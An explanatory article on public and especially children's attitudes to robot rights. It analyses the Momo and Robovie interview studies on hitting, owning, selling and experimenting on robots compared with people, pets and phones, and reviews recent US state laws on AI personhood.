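# Public attitudes to robot rights: owning, selling and experimenting on robots compared with people, animals and objects

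## What does a survey measure when it asks about robot rights?

"Robot rights" is a loose term for questions about how people may treat machines that move, talk or seem to think. These include whether someone may own such a machine, sell it, experiment on it or hit it, and whether anyone apart from the owner has grounds to complain. Philosophers and lawyers have written much of the literature. Harris and Anthis (2021), in *The Moral Consideration of Artificial Entities*, found 294 relevant items, only 20 of which had a psychologist as lead author. Evidence on what ordinary people think comes from a fairly small set of interviews with children, online experiments with adults and opinion polls.

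The same child may object to someone hitting a robot and see nothing wrong with selling it. Such answers can look contradictory, largely because people use "rights" to mean that others have a duty not to harm the robot, that the robot holds some right of its own, or that the law recognises it as a person. Someone can consistently accept the duty and reject the other two.

### Standing, duties and rights

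An entity has moral standing if it counts morally for its own sake, so that mistreating it wrongs the entity itself and not merely its owner. The most direct evidence on the subject comes from interviews with 120 children and adolescents in Shen's (2015) psychology dissertation, *Children's Conceptions of the Moral Standing of a Humanoid Robot*. Shen illustrates moral standing with the example of kicking a door, which is not morally wrong because the door can't feel anything, whereas kicking a person is wrong because the person can be hurt. If the door belongs to a neighbour, the neighbour can object as its owner, but the door itself has not been wronged.

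Moral standing may also come in degrees. In *Robovie, You'll Have to Go into the Closet Now*, Kahn, Kanda and colleagues (2012) give fully functioning people moral standing, rocks and telephone poles none, and infants, comatose people and animals partial standing. Many people would object to placing infants in the middle group, which suggests the scale is less precise than it looks.

Concern for a robot need not imply that the robot has moral standing. In *From Warranty Voids to Uprising Advocacy*, Banks (2021) distinguishes direct consideration, which an entity gets for some value of its own, from indirect consideration, which it gets because of something else. Harris and Anthis report that some scholars want people to treat robots well for the sake of human character. That reason could apply even if robots had no inner life.

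How would a researcher tell the difference in an interview? Kahn and colleagues had 90 children, aged 9, 12 and 15, spend a quarter of an hour with Robovie, a humanoid robot that chatted, showed them an aquarium and played a guessing game. Then a second experimenter broke off the game and put Robovie in a closet, while Robovie protested that this was unfair and that it was scared of the dark. In the interview that followed, a child's objection had to pass three tests before it counted as a moral judgment:

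- The child says that putting Robovie in the closet was not all right.
- The child says it would also be wrong in another country, even if people there normally do it.
- The child gives a moral reason, such as unfairness or harm.

The question about another country is meant to filter out custom. A child who thinks that putting a robot in a closet is wrong here but fine in a country with different customs is describing a rule of etiquette. Asking for a reason matters even more for robots, because a child might object only on behalf of the owner. In the interview studies, then, a moral obligation not to harm means a judgment that the act is wrong, would be wrong in other societies too, and is wrong for the sake of the entity itself.

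Surveys need separate questions about rights. Kahn and colleagues asked whether people could buy and sell Robovie, and asked separately whether it should vote or be paid for its work. They based this separation partly on the treatment of prisoners, who keep the right not to be tortured but may lose the vote and fair pay. Since even human beings can be protected from cruelty without having full civil rights, nobody should assume that the two go together for a robot. Shen examined the right to be free from ownership, which means that nobody may own or sell the holder, and the right to be free from experimentation, which means that nobody may use the holder as the subject of a scientific test.

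### Persons in law, and the case of the dog

Legal personhood is the status of an entity that can hold rights or duties in law. The entity need not be human; companies and ships can qualify. Liebman (2026), in *Legislating Nonpersonhood*, traces the standard definition to the American jurist John Chipman Gray, who defined a person as a subject of legal rights and duties. A rival account by the legal scholar Visa Kurki treats personhood as a bundle of separate items, including the ability to sue, make contracts, own property and be held responsible for a crime, as well as not being property oneself. No single item is necessary or sufficient for personhood.

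A pet dog shows why these distinctions matter. Its owner can buy and sell it, but commits a crime by treating it cruelly. Liebman notes that many animal protection laws now protect animals for their own sake, and a dog can even benefit from property left in trust for it. Yet American judges have repeatedly declined to recognise animals as legal persons, in cases about chimpanzees, elephants and whales. So the dog has moral standing and protection from harm, but no right to be free from ownership and no legal personhood. A company, by contrast, is a legal person, though nobody thinks it can suffer.

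Legal status is also poor evidence of moral standing, because the law can permit things that are wrong. American law once allowed enslaved people to be sold as property, while also holding them criminally responsible for what they did.

In late 2026, robots are property. The first 1,000 units of the humanoid Pepper sold out in Japan within a minute in June 2015, at ¥198,000 each, according to Shen, and the legal nature of such a sale has not changed since. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) confirms that AI systems are not legal persons under current US law, though it remains open whether the law should class them as products, services or something else. Several states have banned AI personhood or are considering a ban. Idaho passed one in 2022, and Utah Code's *Legal Personhood* (2024) forbids courts and legislators to grant legal personhood to artificial intelligence,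 inanimate objects or nonhuman animals. Tennessee followed in April 2026 with a law that excludes AI, software and any type of machine from the definition of "person", according to the bill-tracking site FastDemocracy. AI Frontiers also counts North Dakota's 2023 law as a ban, but Liebman points out that legislators removed the prohibition before passing it and left only a general definition of "person". Oklahoma's House voted 94 to 2 for a similar bill in March 2026, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026), which also reports a pending court challenge to Utah's law. A bill before the Ohio Legislature would declare AI systems nonsentient and define who counts as their "owner". The newest proposal is from Kentucky, where a state representative wants to confirm that AI cannot be a person or a shield from criminal liability, the radio reporter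 James writes in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (2026).

The best-known proposal in the other direction came from the European Parliament, which passed a resolution in 2017 suggesting that the most sophisticated autonomous robots might, in the long run, have "the status of electronic persons". Gunkel, Gerdes and Coeckelbergh (2022), in *Should Robots Have Standing?*, recall that the idea met both enthusiasm and resistance. They also summarise an analysis by the jurist Avila Negri, which finds that such proposals use company law as their model. Electronic personality resembles the status of a firm much more than the protection of a dog, so opposing it in a poll does not show what a respondent thinks about hitting robots.

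### Two ways of asking

Researchers mostly ask one of two kinds of question, which sound similar but aren't interchangeable. A permissibility question has the form "Is it all right or not all right to do this to the entity?" A rights question has the form "Does the entity have a right that nobody do this to it?"

The permissibility question doesn't distinguish concern for a robot from other reasons not to harm it. Kahn and colleagues illustrate this with AIBO, a robot dog that Sony sold for about $1,500. In a 2009 study by Melson and colleagues, 76 percent of children granted moral standing to AIBO, compared with 86 percent for a living dog. But two of the five questions behind this result were whether it would be OK to throw AIBO in the garbage and whether it would be OK to destroy it, and the researchers read "not OK" as a sign of moral standing. Someone could give the same answer about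 an expensive computer because smashing it would be a waste. Early animal law is ambiguous in the same way. American states began to punish cruelty to animals in 1821, but Liebman notes that the purpose was often to protect public morals and the owner's property.

Friedman, Kahn and Hagman examined more than 3,000 postings in AIBO discussion forums in 2003 and found that only 12 percent affirmed that the robot had moral standing, although 60 percent gave it mental states. The figure for moral standing in interviews with children was 76 percent. The forum members were presumably adults, so age may account for some of the gap. But they discussed moral standing only if they chose to, whereas the children had to answer a question about it. Neither figure can therefore be taken as the share of people who think that a robot dog matters morally.

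Rights questions have the opposite fault because they can miss real concern. A respondent may think it wrong to torment a robot but still hesitate at the word "right", which suggests courts and constitutions. Harris and Anthis note that moral and legal rights are each only one way an entity can receive moral consideration. "Personhood" is a worse term because even lawmakers can describe it inaccurately. The sponsor of Utah's personhood statute told fellow legislators, "It identifies 'personhood' as a human being, and that's it", although the statute's own definition also covers the rights and obligations of persons other than individuals. People answering an online questionnaire can hardly be expected to be more accurate. Banks mentions research suggesting that American opposition to robot rights may partly reflect such misinformation.

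The obvious way to find out whether people object for the robot's sake or its owner's is to ask them why. Kahn and colleagues also asked children to imagine aliens arriving on an Earth with no humans left, only robots like Robovie, and to say how the aliens should behave. In that scenario there is no owner to offend, so any remaining objection is more plausibly about the robots.

### Something to compare the robot with

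Suppose, using invented figures, that 70 percent of respondents say it is not all right to smash a robot. That number is hard to interpret on its own. If 65 percent say the same about a phone, respondents are treating the robot much like any other gadget. If only 5 percent do, most respondents object to smashing the robot for some reason that doesn't apply to the phone. Researchers therefore ask the same question about a person, animal or object, called a comparison entity, and compare the answers with those for the robot.

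A person is the natural upper anchor because nearly everyone agrees that people have moral standing. If respondents don't object when the victim is human, they have probably misunderstood the question. An ordinary object is the lower anchor. Kahn and colleagues asked about putting a person or a broom in a closet. Shen compared robots with a human, a pet and a basic phone. The pet is especially useful because a robot might also fall between a person and an object. The AIBO result of 76 percent came with a comparison to a living dog but not to an expensive computer, so it is unclear how much of the result was about money.

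When Shen was writing, some humanoid robots for the home cost only hundreds of dollars, while the research robot NAO cost $7,990. A basic phone is a good lower anchor because it can show that people don't object to everything, but it costs much less than a NAO. People could therefore give the robot a higher score than the phone because they worry about breaking something expensive. This is another reason to ask respondents for an explanation as well as a verdict.

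### Interviews, experiments and polls

Interviews are the best way to get that explanation. The interviews about Robovie lasted 50 minutes, and the interviewer sometimes challenged children to make their reasons clearer. But interview studies tend to have few participants. Shen's 120 participants came from two age groups, and half of each group met a robot while the other half met a virtual agent, an on-screen character with speech and facial expressions. Each of the four resulting groups had 30 people, so a single child shifts a group's percentage by more than three points. Even with a perfectly random sample, a result of 50 percent from 30 people has a margin of error of about 18 points either way, compared with about 3 points for 1,000 people.

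A small sample matters less when the same people judge every entity. Each of Shen's participants judged the human, the pet, the phone and either the robot or the virtual agent, so a child who objects to everything raises all the scores together and the differences between them remain. The comparison between the robot and the virtual agent lacks this advantage because different children met each one. Neither design makes a local sample representative of the public. Kahn and colleagues recruited through a university's pool of child participants, and 73 of the 86 children who stated their race or ethnicity were White.

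Online studies reach more people for less effort. Banks surveyed 442 US residents through Prolific, a company that supplies paid participants, and matched them to census estimates for sex, race, age and political ideology. Matching makes a sample resemble the population on the chosen traits, but people who sign up for paid surveys may still differ from those who don't. This is a much bigger problem for polls that try to measure a country's level of support than for experiments. If researchers randomly give participants different descriptions of a robot, they can attribute a difference in the answers to the descriptions, even when the sample's overall level of support doesn't match the population's.

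Some survey results are percentages and others are mean ratings. A percentage gives the share of people who took a position. A mean rating averages scores on a scale, such as how serious it was to hit the robot, and can hide disagreement. On a scale from 1 to 7, an average of 4 could come from most people choosing scores near 4 or from half choosing 1 and half choosing 7. A mean above the midpoint also doesn't imply that a majority agreed. Shen reports percentages for judgments about hitting, ownership and experimentation, and mean ratings for how serious the hitting was.

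Studies also differ in what robot, if any, they show respondents. Participants in Banks's survey watched a recorded introduction by one of three robots, while the children in the closet study shook hands with Robovie and got a hug from it. A hidden operator controlled Robovie remotely to produce behaviour beyond what the robot could manage alone. When a poll gives no description of a robot, respondents have to imagine one, and Harris and Anthis observe that many people imagine something humanoid.

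## How does a robot compare with a person, a pet and a phone?

Shen used a toy robot called RoboMe, about 12 inches tall, with wheels for legs and an iPhone for a head. The iPhone provided its face, voice and speech recognition. Shen named it Momo because that could be the name of a robot, a person or a pet. Momo was much cheaper than a research robot like NAO and, unlike Robovie, it had no hidden operator, so participants met the sort of machine that a family could buy in 2015.

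The iPhone also made it easy to produce a matching virtual agent. Shen took the phone out of the robot and put it on a stand. The face, voice and programmed replies stayed the same, but the agent had no body and couldn't shake hands or dance. The younger children were 8 or 9 years old and the adolescents 14 or 15. Each was randomly assigned to meet one version of Momo.

### Eight minutes with Momo

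Each child first talked with Momo for about eight minutes. Momo introduced itself, described its hobbies, danced to a clip of music and made a fart noise. When the child paid it a compliment, it replied that the child was its best friend. After that the child could say anything, and Momo mostly failed to give a sensible answer. For example, when asked its favourite colour, it might reply that it was new to the University of Washington. Shen made sure that every child saw at least two such failures, so the children had good reason to doubt how much Momo understood.

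Then a research assistant came in to fetch a book and asked to try. The assistant asked Momo "How are you?" five times, and each time Momo either stayed silent or answered a different question, such as how old it was. The assistant grew visibly annoyed, hit Momo on the head with the book and left. Momo's face looked shocked, then dazed, then went blank, while it reported aloud that it had lost data and that its personality file was missing. The researcher said that someone would have to check on Momo later, and carried it out of the room.

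The interview began straight away and lasted about half an hour. The researcher asked whether it was all right to have hit Momo, why, and whether it would be all right in the Comoros, where people supposedly hit robots whenever they get frustrated. The Robovie study used the same three tests of moral obligation. The researcher then asked participants to imagine someone hitting another child, a pet and a basic phone in the same situation. If an answer left it unclear who suffered from the damage, the researcher asked whether the damage mattered to Momo, to Momo's owner or to both.

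That follow-up could lead children to say "both", since that is an easy answer, but hardly any of them decided that hitting mattered to the phone when they got the same follow-up about it. A more serious worry is that participants had just watched someone hit Momo but only imagined the other three cases. Watching the scene may have raised Momo's score and so widened the gap between Momo and the phone.

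### Who minds the hitting, and for whose sake?

These are the results for the 60 participants who met the robot. "Moral obligation" is the share who passed all three tests, and seriousness runs from 1 (all right to hit) to 9 (not all right to hit).

| Target of the hit | "Not all right", ages 8–9 | "Not all right", ages 14–15 | Moral obligation, ages 8–9 | Moral obligation, ages 14–15 | Mean seriousness, ages 8–9 | Mean seriousness, ages 14–15 |
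|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot Momo | 100% | 90% | 93% | 43% | 7.4 | 5.8 |
| Human | 100% | 100% | 100% | 97% | 8.5 | 8.8 |
| Pet | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 8.3 | 8.6 |
| Basic phone | 70% | 47% | 3% | 0% | 5.1 | 3.8 |

People can object to hitting something without seeing a moral obligation to it. Seventy percent of the younger children objected to hitting the phone, but only one child passed all three tests for such an obligation. Nearly all of the younger group's objections to hitting Momo passed the same tests. Among the adolescents, 27 of 30 objected to hitting Momo, but only 13 saw a moral obligation to the robot itself. Shen correctly reports that a majority of participants, 68 percent, saw such an obligation, but that figure combines two very different age groups, and there was no majority among the adolescents.

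Momo fell between the phone and the pet in the seriousness ratings, but these ratings mix concern for the robot with concern for property, so they don't measure only how much each entity matters. Across the robot and virtual agent groups, 60 participants saw no moral obligation to Momo, yet 36 of them rated the hit at 5 or higher. All 36 had mentioned harm to people, mostly the loss of somebody's belongings.

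The results for the virtual agent support the same point. Only 47 percent of the younger children and 17 percent of the adolescents who met the agent saw a moral obligation not to hit it, about half the robot's figures or less. But the younger children's average seriousness rating was 7.2, almost the same as for the robot. Shen suggests they may have found hitting someone's iPhone about as bad as hitting someone's robot. The adolescents' average was 4.5 for the virtual agent and 5.8 for the robot, a difference that could be due to chance.

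So a body made participants more likely to think that hitting wronged Momo. Concern about physical damage didn't account for this. Some younger children did say that the book could hurt the robot, while nobody said this of the virtual agent. But when Shen ignored every reason about physical harm, the percentages for the robot didn't change, because everyone who had worried about its body had also given another moral reason, usually its feelings. The comparison can't isolate the effect of the body entirely, because the robot also shook hands and danced.

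### Feelings that somebody programmed

The figures of 93 and 43 percent depend on which reasons count as moral. Earlier researchers accepted reasons such as harm, unfairness and the violation of a right. Shen added appeals to an entity's emotions, including emotions that exist only because someone programmed them, which the dissertation calls "artificial emotion". Without Shen's addition, the figures for the robot fall to 77 percent for the younger group and 30 percent for the adolescents.

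There are good reasons to accept a plain appeal to emotion. If a child says that nobody should hit Tommy because Tommy has feelings, researchers take this to mean that hitting would hurt those feelings. They should presumably interpret the same sentence about Momo in the same way.

Some participants gave reasons based on artificial emotion. One 14-year-old thought that Momo looked as if it cared, though she didn't know whether it had real feelings. Another conceded that code might force a robot to feel sad, but insisted that such robots "are still sad". A 15-year-old who had met the virtual agent said that its feelings were not the same as human ones, but that being mean to it would still make it sad. Nobody gave this kind of reason for the phone, which also runs on software but does not display emotion.

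The children who gave artificial-emotion answers knew that somebody had programmed Momo's sadness and thought it counted anyway. They can't simply have overlooked that Momo was a machine, which is evidence against the objection that children protect robots only because they mistake them for living things. Their answers don't show whether Momo felt anything, and Shen cites the argument that people respond to machines as if machines had emotions, although they have none.

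Younger children and adolescents appealed to artificial emotion about equally often, in 12 of 60 and 11 of 60 cases across the robot and the virtual agent. For the robot alone, 10 of the 30 younger children and 7 of the 30 adolescents did so. Shen reports these robot figures as 36 percent and 54 percent, which makes the reasoning look more typical of adolescents, but those are percentages of only the participants who saw a moral obligation. Younger children who objected also gave many other reasons, mainly that Momo had feelings and was hurt by the hit. Adolescents rarely said this, and five of the 13 who objected talked about fairness instead.

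### Owning, selling and experimenting

Later in the interview, the researcher asked participants two questions about owning and selling Momo. The permissibility question was "Is it all right or not all right to own and sell Momo?" The rights question was whether "robot technologies like Momo have the right to not be owned and sold". Participants answered the same questions about a human, a pet and a basic phone, in varying order.

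The questions about experimentation came with a story in which scientists had discovered a new electromagnetic wave that could be better than X-rays at helping doctors work out why people are sick. The scientists didn't yet know what could happen when someone used it, so they wanted to do some experiments. The questions were whether it would be all right to experiment on Momo and whether robots like Momo have a right not to be experimented on.

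The table shows the percentage of people who took the entity's side on each question. "Momo" means the robot in the two middle columns and the virtual agent in the last two. Most percentages are based on 30 people, and a few are based on 28 or 29.

| Question and entity | Met the robot, ages 8–9 | Met the robot, ages 14–15 | Met the virtual agent, ages 8–9 | Met the virtual agent, ages 14–15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
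| **Not all right to own and sell** | | | | |
| Momo | 7 | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| Human | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Pet | 3 | 7 | 3 | 7 |
| Basic phone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Has a right to be free from ownership** | | | | |
| Momo | 7 | 3 | 13 | 7 |
| Human | 100 | 97 | 100 | 100 |
| Pet | 10 | 20 | 23 | 20 |
| Basic phone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Not all right to experiment on** | | | | |
| Momo | 55 | 3 | 30 | 7 |
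| Human | 100 | 100 | 100 | 97 |
| Pet | 90 | 67 | 70 | 63 |
| Basic phone | 10 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| **Has a right to be free from experimentation** | | | | |
| Momo | 69 | 3 | 27 | 3 |
| Human | 100 | 100 | 100 | 97 |
| Pet | 93 | 70 | 77 | 66 |
| Basic phone | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When judging ownership, participants distinguished only between people and everything else. The percentages convert to 6 of 120 participants who objected to owning and selling the robot Momo, and 6 of 119 who objected to owning and selling a pet. The comparison with pets is the most useful in the study because nearly all the children also thought it wrong, for the animal's own sake, to hit a dog or cat. The result for Momo therefore doesn't show that children regard robots as mere things. Accepting the sale of something is very weak evidence that it doesn't matter morally.

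Similar percentages can also reflect different ideas of ownership. Two participants accepted the sale of robots, but only one saw a robot as a gadget, reasoning, "how you own a phone, you can own a robot". The other said that owning robots and treating them with respect "would be no different than having a well treated pet".

The age groups differed sharply on experimentation. Among those who met the robot, 20 of the 29 younger children (69 percent) said that robots like Momo had a right to be free from experimentation, compared with 1 of the 30 adolescents (3 percent). The younger children placed the robot below the pet but far above the phone, while the adolescents grouped it with the phone.

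These figures aren't directly comparable with the 93 and 43 percent for hitting, because the standards were different. An objection to hitting counted as a moral obligation only if it passed three tests, whereas answers about experimentation were counted as given. Participants were not asked about experimentation in another country, and the dissertation doesn't analyse the reasons for their answers. On permissibility alone, 90 percent of the adolescents objected to hitting the robot and 3 percent to experimenting on it, which is a wider gap than the one between the headline figures.

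The younger children's objection to experiments does not seem to be mainly about property. Only 3 of 29 children objected to experimenting on a phone, although 21 of 30 had objected to hitting one, so worries about breakage and waste evidently had much less influence on their answers about experiments.

### Why the adolescents allowed the experiment

Shen explains the age difference with a distinction from research on children's rights between nurturance rights (to care and protection) and self-determination rights (to control one's own life). Children between 8 and 12 mainly support nurturance rights, and by 14 they shift towards self-determination rights. An experiment raises both issues, because it may do harm and may take place without consent. On this account, the younger children thought about harm and protected the robot, Momo, while the adolescents thought about freedom of choice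 and didn't think Momo had any.

This is hard to accept as the full explanation, given the adolescents' answers about the pet. They almost never objected to owning and selling a pet, so they can't have cared much about pets' self-determination. Yet about two thirds of them objected to experimenting on one, so they were clearly still thinking about harm to animals. A simpler possibility is that they didn't expect the wave to harm a robot. The story is about a medical scan, and it seems fairly sensible to try that first on a machine without a living body. A different experiment, such as one that might erase Momo's memory, could have produced a different result.

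For hitting, where the adolescents were also less protective, Shen offers three other explanations. Adolescents may understand better what a robot is, they may be better at weighing a dramatic scene against the facts about the victim, or Momo may have been too crude to win them over. The results don't show which is right, but they give some evidence against a fourth explanation, that familiarity with technology makes the difference. The adolescents had used phones and computers more, but experience with phones, robots or computers didn't predict whether a participant saw a moral obligation to Momo.

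### One comparison by hand

Among the younger children, 20 of the 29 who met the physical robot said it had a right to be free from experimentation, while 8 of the 30 who met the virtual agent said the same about it.

Altogether, 28 of the 59 children (47.5 percent) said yes. If the body made no difference, about the same share of each group should have said yes, which gives 13.76 children in the robot group and 14.24 in the virtual agent group. The other expected numbers follow by subtraction.

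| Group | Said yes (expected) | Did not say yes (expected) |
|---|---|---|
| Met the robot | 20 (13.76) | 9 (15.24) |
| Met the virtual agent | 8 (14.24) | 22 (15.76) |

Every cell is off by 6.24 children. To get chi-square, one squares that difference, divides it by the expected number in each cell and adds up the results:

38.90/13.76 + 38.90/15.24 + 38.90/14.24 + 38.90/15.76 = 2.83 + 2.55 + 2.73 + 2.47 = 10.58

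With a table of this size, chance alone produces a value above 3.84 about one time in twenty, and a value of 10.58 or more roughly one time in 900. Shen ran many such tests, some of which would look impressive by luck, and so adjusted the probability upwards to about one in 250. That is still strong evidence of a real difference, but the size of that difference is much less certain. The observed gap is 42 percentage points, with a standard 95 percent interval from about 19 to 65.

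The result is less convincing on the question of whether experiments are permissible. Sixteen of 29 children said it was not all right to experiment on the robot, and 9 of 30 said so of the virtual agent. Chi-square is 3.83, just under the usual threshold even before any adjustment. Compared with the question about rights, four fewer children answered in the robot's favour and one more in the virtual agent's. This small shift does not justify concluding that having a body affects children's views of a robot's rights but not their views of experimenting on it.

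The zeros in the large table also need care. None of the 30 adolescents who met the robot objected to owning and selling it. But if 5 percent of all comparable adolescents would object, the chance that a random group of 30 contains no objector is 0.95 to the power of 30, or 21 percent, so the study could easily have missed them. If 10 percent would object, the chance is still 4 percent. A result of 0 out of 30 rules out widespread opposition, but it can't show whether nobody would object or one adolescent in fifteen would. The age gap on experimentation is much more reliable, because the difference between 20 of 29 and 1 of 30 is too large to be explained by a few unusual children.

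### What the questions ran together

"Own and sell" combines two questions. Shen's coding manual, the set of rules for sorting answers, has a category for participants who accept owning an entity but not selling it, but the published percentages don't show how many there were. The distinction may not matter much for robots. Children in the earlier Robovie study answered separately about owning and selling, and Shen reports that 14 percent objected to owning that robot and 11 percent to selling it. The distinction could matter a great deal for pets, since many people keep a dog for life and would never sell it.

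The coding manual also treats conditional answers differently depending on the topic. Children who said that hitting Momo was all right in some circumstances and wrong in others were counted as objecting, but those who said that people may own and sell pets as long as they treat them well were counted as accepting. There is a case for this, because a child who asks only for good treatment does accept ownership. But it widens the gap between the results for hitting and ownership, and the tables don't show by how much.

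A bigger problem is that the question about the human in the experiment story was worded differently. In early trials, practically every child thought experimenting on people was fine if they volunteered, as the children themselves had just done. Shen therefore added "without the human agreeing to it" to the question about the human, but added nothing similar for the robot, pet or phone. The near-unanimous protection of humans is partly a response to the missing consent, so the human is a poor benchmark here and the pet is a better one.

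Consent may well have mattered for Momo too. One participant objected to the experiment because Momo, unlike animals and phones, could talk and might tell the scientists to stop. Another thought it was all right to experiment on a phone because a phone can't say yes or no. If the interviewer had asked about experimenting on Momo without its agreement, more participants might have treated it as able to refuse.

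Only 6 of 119 participants said it was not all right to own and sell a pet, but 22 said that pets had a right to be free from ownership. So at least 16 people said pets had this right without objecting to owning and selling them. Taken literally, this makes little sense, since a right to be free from ownership should make owning a pet wrong.

Some of the recorded explanations suggest that these participants understood the right as a way for an unhappy pet or robot to leave its owner, which is compatible with ownership as long as the arrangement suits both sides. One said that Momo ought to have the right if it didn't want an owner and wished to be on its own. Another said that a pet's right depended on whether it liked the person. The interviewer asked participants for their reasons, but the published tables give only the share who affirmed the right. For experiments, the wording made less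 difference to support for pets, which rose only from 72 to 76 percent across the whole sample.

### Partial moral standing

Shen concludes that children and adolescents both gave the robot, Momo, partial moral standing, but understood this standing differently. The younger children saw Momo as similar to a pet, while Shen describes the adolescents' view as one of "partial moral obligation and no rights". The two groups largely agreed with each other about how to treat humans, pets and phones, so their disagreement was specifically about the robot.

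Comparing the robot to a pet is fair for hitting and ownership, but less so for experimentation. Among the younger children, Shen finds only one statistically significant difference between the two, on whether it was all right to experiment on each. On the matching rights question, the pet scored 93 percent and the robot 69 percent. That gap was not statistically significant, but the group had only about 30 children, so the result doesn't show that they saw the two as equal. A larger study could easily find that children rank robots below pets on both questions.

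"Partial moral obligation" describes a divided group, in which 13 adolescents passed all three tests and 17 didn't. It doesn't mean that the typical adolescent felt a weak duty towards the robot. "No rights" covers only the two rights in the interview, and it is very slightly too strong because one adolescent affirmed each of them for the robot.

Shen links these results to the hypothesis that social robots are becoming a new category of being, which people see neither as living things nor as ordinary objects. The adolescents fit this hypothesis best, since they protected the robot more than a phone from being hit but no more than a phone from experiments. The younger children fit it less well. People already have a category for things they may own and sell but must not hurt, and it includes family dogs.

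The sample limits how widely these results apply. The children came from a university's volunteer pool in the Seattle area, more than 80 percent of them were White, and most had a parent with a graduate degree. Over 60 percent of the families reported an income above $100,000, in a county where the median was about $72,000. Shen is reassured that the children's answers about humans, animals and phones agree with earlier research. But almost everybody agrees about whether one may sell a human or a phone, so this doesn't show that children elsewhere would agree with these children about a robot.

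The study also included no adults, so Shen could only guess that very few adults would have seen a moral obligation to a robot as simple as Momo. Shen regarded Momo as a baseline for studies of more capable machines.

The people who thought the robot should be protected usually also accepted that it could be owned. Of the 30 younger children who met the robot, 28 saw a moral obligation not to hit it and 28 raised no objection to owning and selling it, so at least 26 did both. All 13 adolescents who thought that hitting wronged the robot were content for someone to own and sell it.

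## Why do people accept owning a robot that they think should not be harmed?

An earlier study than Shen's, by Kahn and colleagues, also found children who objected to mistreating a robot but accepted that someone could own it. The robot was Robovie, a remote-controlled humanoid that protested when an experimenter put it in a closet. Of the 90 participants, 49 said that putting Robovie in the closet was not all right, but only 13 said that a person cannot own it. At least 36 therefore objected to the closet without ruling out ownership.

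The table shows the percentage who gave the answer most favourable to Robovie. The last four rows come from the story in which aliens arrive on an Earth with robots but no humans.

| Question (answer in Robovie's favour) | Age 9 | Age 12 | Age 15 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put Robovie in the closet (not all right) | 57 | 70 | 37 | 54 |
| Stop Robovie's turn in the game (not all right) | 70 | 93 | 57 | 73 |
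| Can a person own Robovie? (no) | 13 | 20 | 10 | 14 |
| Can a person sell Robovie? (no) | 17 | 12 | 3 | 11 |
| Should Robovie vote for president? (yes) | 53 | 27 | 20 | 33 |
| Should Robovie get paid for teaching? (yes) | 50 | 50 | 24 | 42 |
| Aliens store Robovie in a warehouse for years (not all right) | 87 | 80 | 50 | 72 |
| Aliens make Robovie their maid (not all right) | 83 | 77 | 57 | 72 |
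| Aliens sell Robovie (not all right) | 70 | 73 | 47 | 63 |
| Aliens crush Robovie for recycling (not all right) | 87 | 93 | 57 | 79 |

All the children thought it was fine to put a broom in a closet, and 98 percent thought it was wrong to do this to a person. Robovie was roughly halfway between, at 54 percent. When Kahn and colleagues applied their three tests for a moral judgment, the figures fell to 31 percent for Robovie and 74 percent for a person. About a quarter of the children evidently objected to shutting a person in a closet but either made allowances for local custom or gave a reason that didn't count as moral. Robovie's 31 percent is therefore better compared with the 74 percent for a person than with 100 percent.

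The reasons for objecting were similar for Robovie and the person. Welfare came up 50 percent of the time for Robovie and 55 percent for the person. Fairness came up more often for Robovie (35 percent, against 10 percent for the person), probably because Robovie had just complained that stopping the game was unfair. *Coding Manual for the "Robovie, You Need to Go into the Closet Now!" Study* (Kahn, Kanda and colleagues, 2010) reproduces some of the answers. One child said it was almost like putting a little kid into the closet. Another saw no problem, because Robovie was only machine parts and somebody had programmed its emotions.

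The 15-year-olds gave Robovie the least support on nearly every question. They averaged 5.6 favourable answers to 14 moral questions, compared with 8.6 for the two younger groups together. They also disagreed with each other more. When Kahn and colleagues sorted all the children into four groups by their overall views, the most sceptical group included 14 of the 30 15-year-olds, 6 of the 9-year-olds and 5 of the 12-year-olds. Answers about ownership showed no such trend, since four, six and three children in the three age groups answered "no".

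### Ownership as a question of liberty

Kahn and colleagues classed buying and selling as a matter of "civil liberties" rather than as a kind of harm. They took this distinction from the literature on animal rights, citing the philosopher Tom Regan. They don't explain it, but dog ownership illustrates the difference, since an owner can treat a dog kindly and still decide where it lives and with whom.

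They put voting and pay in another category, "civil rights". Surprisingly, 30 children said that Robovie should vote in presidential elections, while only 13 said that nobody can own it. At least 17 children therefore supported a vote for Robovie without denying that it could have an owner. Children who favoured the vote sometimes compared Robovie with women in the early 1900s.

People who talk about robots in those terms presumably don't see them as just merchandise, so the ownership question may have measured something other than moral approval. The wording also suggests this, because the interviewer asked whether it was "all right" to put Robovie in the closet, but asked "Can a person own Robovie?" and "Can a person sell Robovie?" A child could answer yes to those simply because shops sell robots. The interviewer asked children to explain their answers about the closet, voting and pay,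 but not about ownership.

The scoring also makes acceptance look firmer than it was. Coders could record an in-between answer, such as that someone might own Robovie the way parents "own" their child. The published 14 percent counts only clear denials, so the other 86 percent includes children who gave in-between answers or couldn't decide. The interviewer also asked whether Robovie, as something to own, was most like a human, a dog, a computer or a broom. The 2012 article doesn't report the answers, which would have been the ideal comparison for this question.

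### When aliens do the selling

Only 11 percent of the children said that a person cannot sell Robovie, but 63 percent said that it was not all right for aliens to sell it to other aliens on their home planet. At least 47 of the 90 children objected to the aliens' sale but had not clearly said that a person cannot sell Robovie. Among the 15-year-olds, one said that a person cannot sell Robovie, and 14 objected to the aliens' sale.

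The wording had changed from "can" to "all right", but the sellers were also now the aliens. They had never bought Robovie, and by this point in the story they had locked it in a warehouse for two years and turned it into a servant. One child complained that the aliens didn't really own Robovie. That is an objection to theft, and someone who accepts owning robots could also make it. Others called the sale slavery, and one still did when the interviewer asked whether that applied even to a robot. Some defended the sale, arguing that the aliens could keep what they had found because nobody else had claimed it.

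Shen's later study helps separate the effects of the two changes. Shen left out the aliens and asked whether it was "all right" to own and sell Momo, and hardly anybody objected. So the aliens probably raised the figure more than the wording did, although Momo was a much simpler robot than Robovie and may have received less sympathy. The 63 percent is therefore not good evidence that people oppose selling robots in general.

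Even with no people left in the story, support for Robovie was about as strong as on the questions about the closet and the game. One child still gave a human reason for not crushing Robovie, saying it would be all that remained of our civilisation. But the results make it unlikely that most children objected on behalf of the laboratory that owned the robot.

### Were the children playing along?

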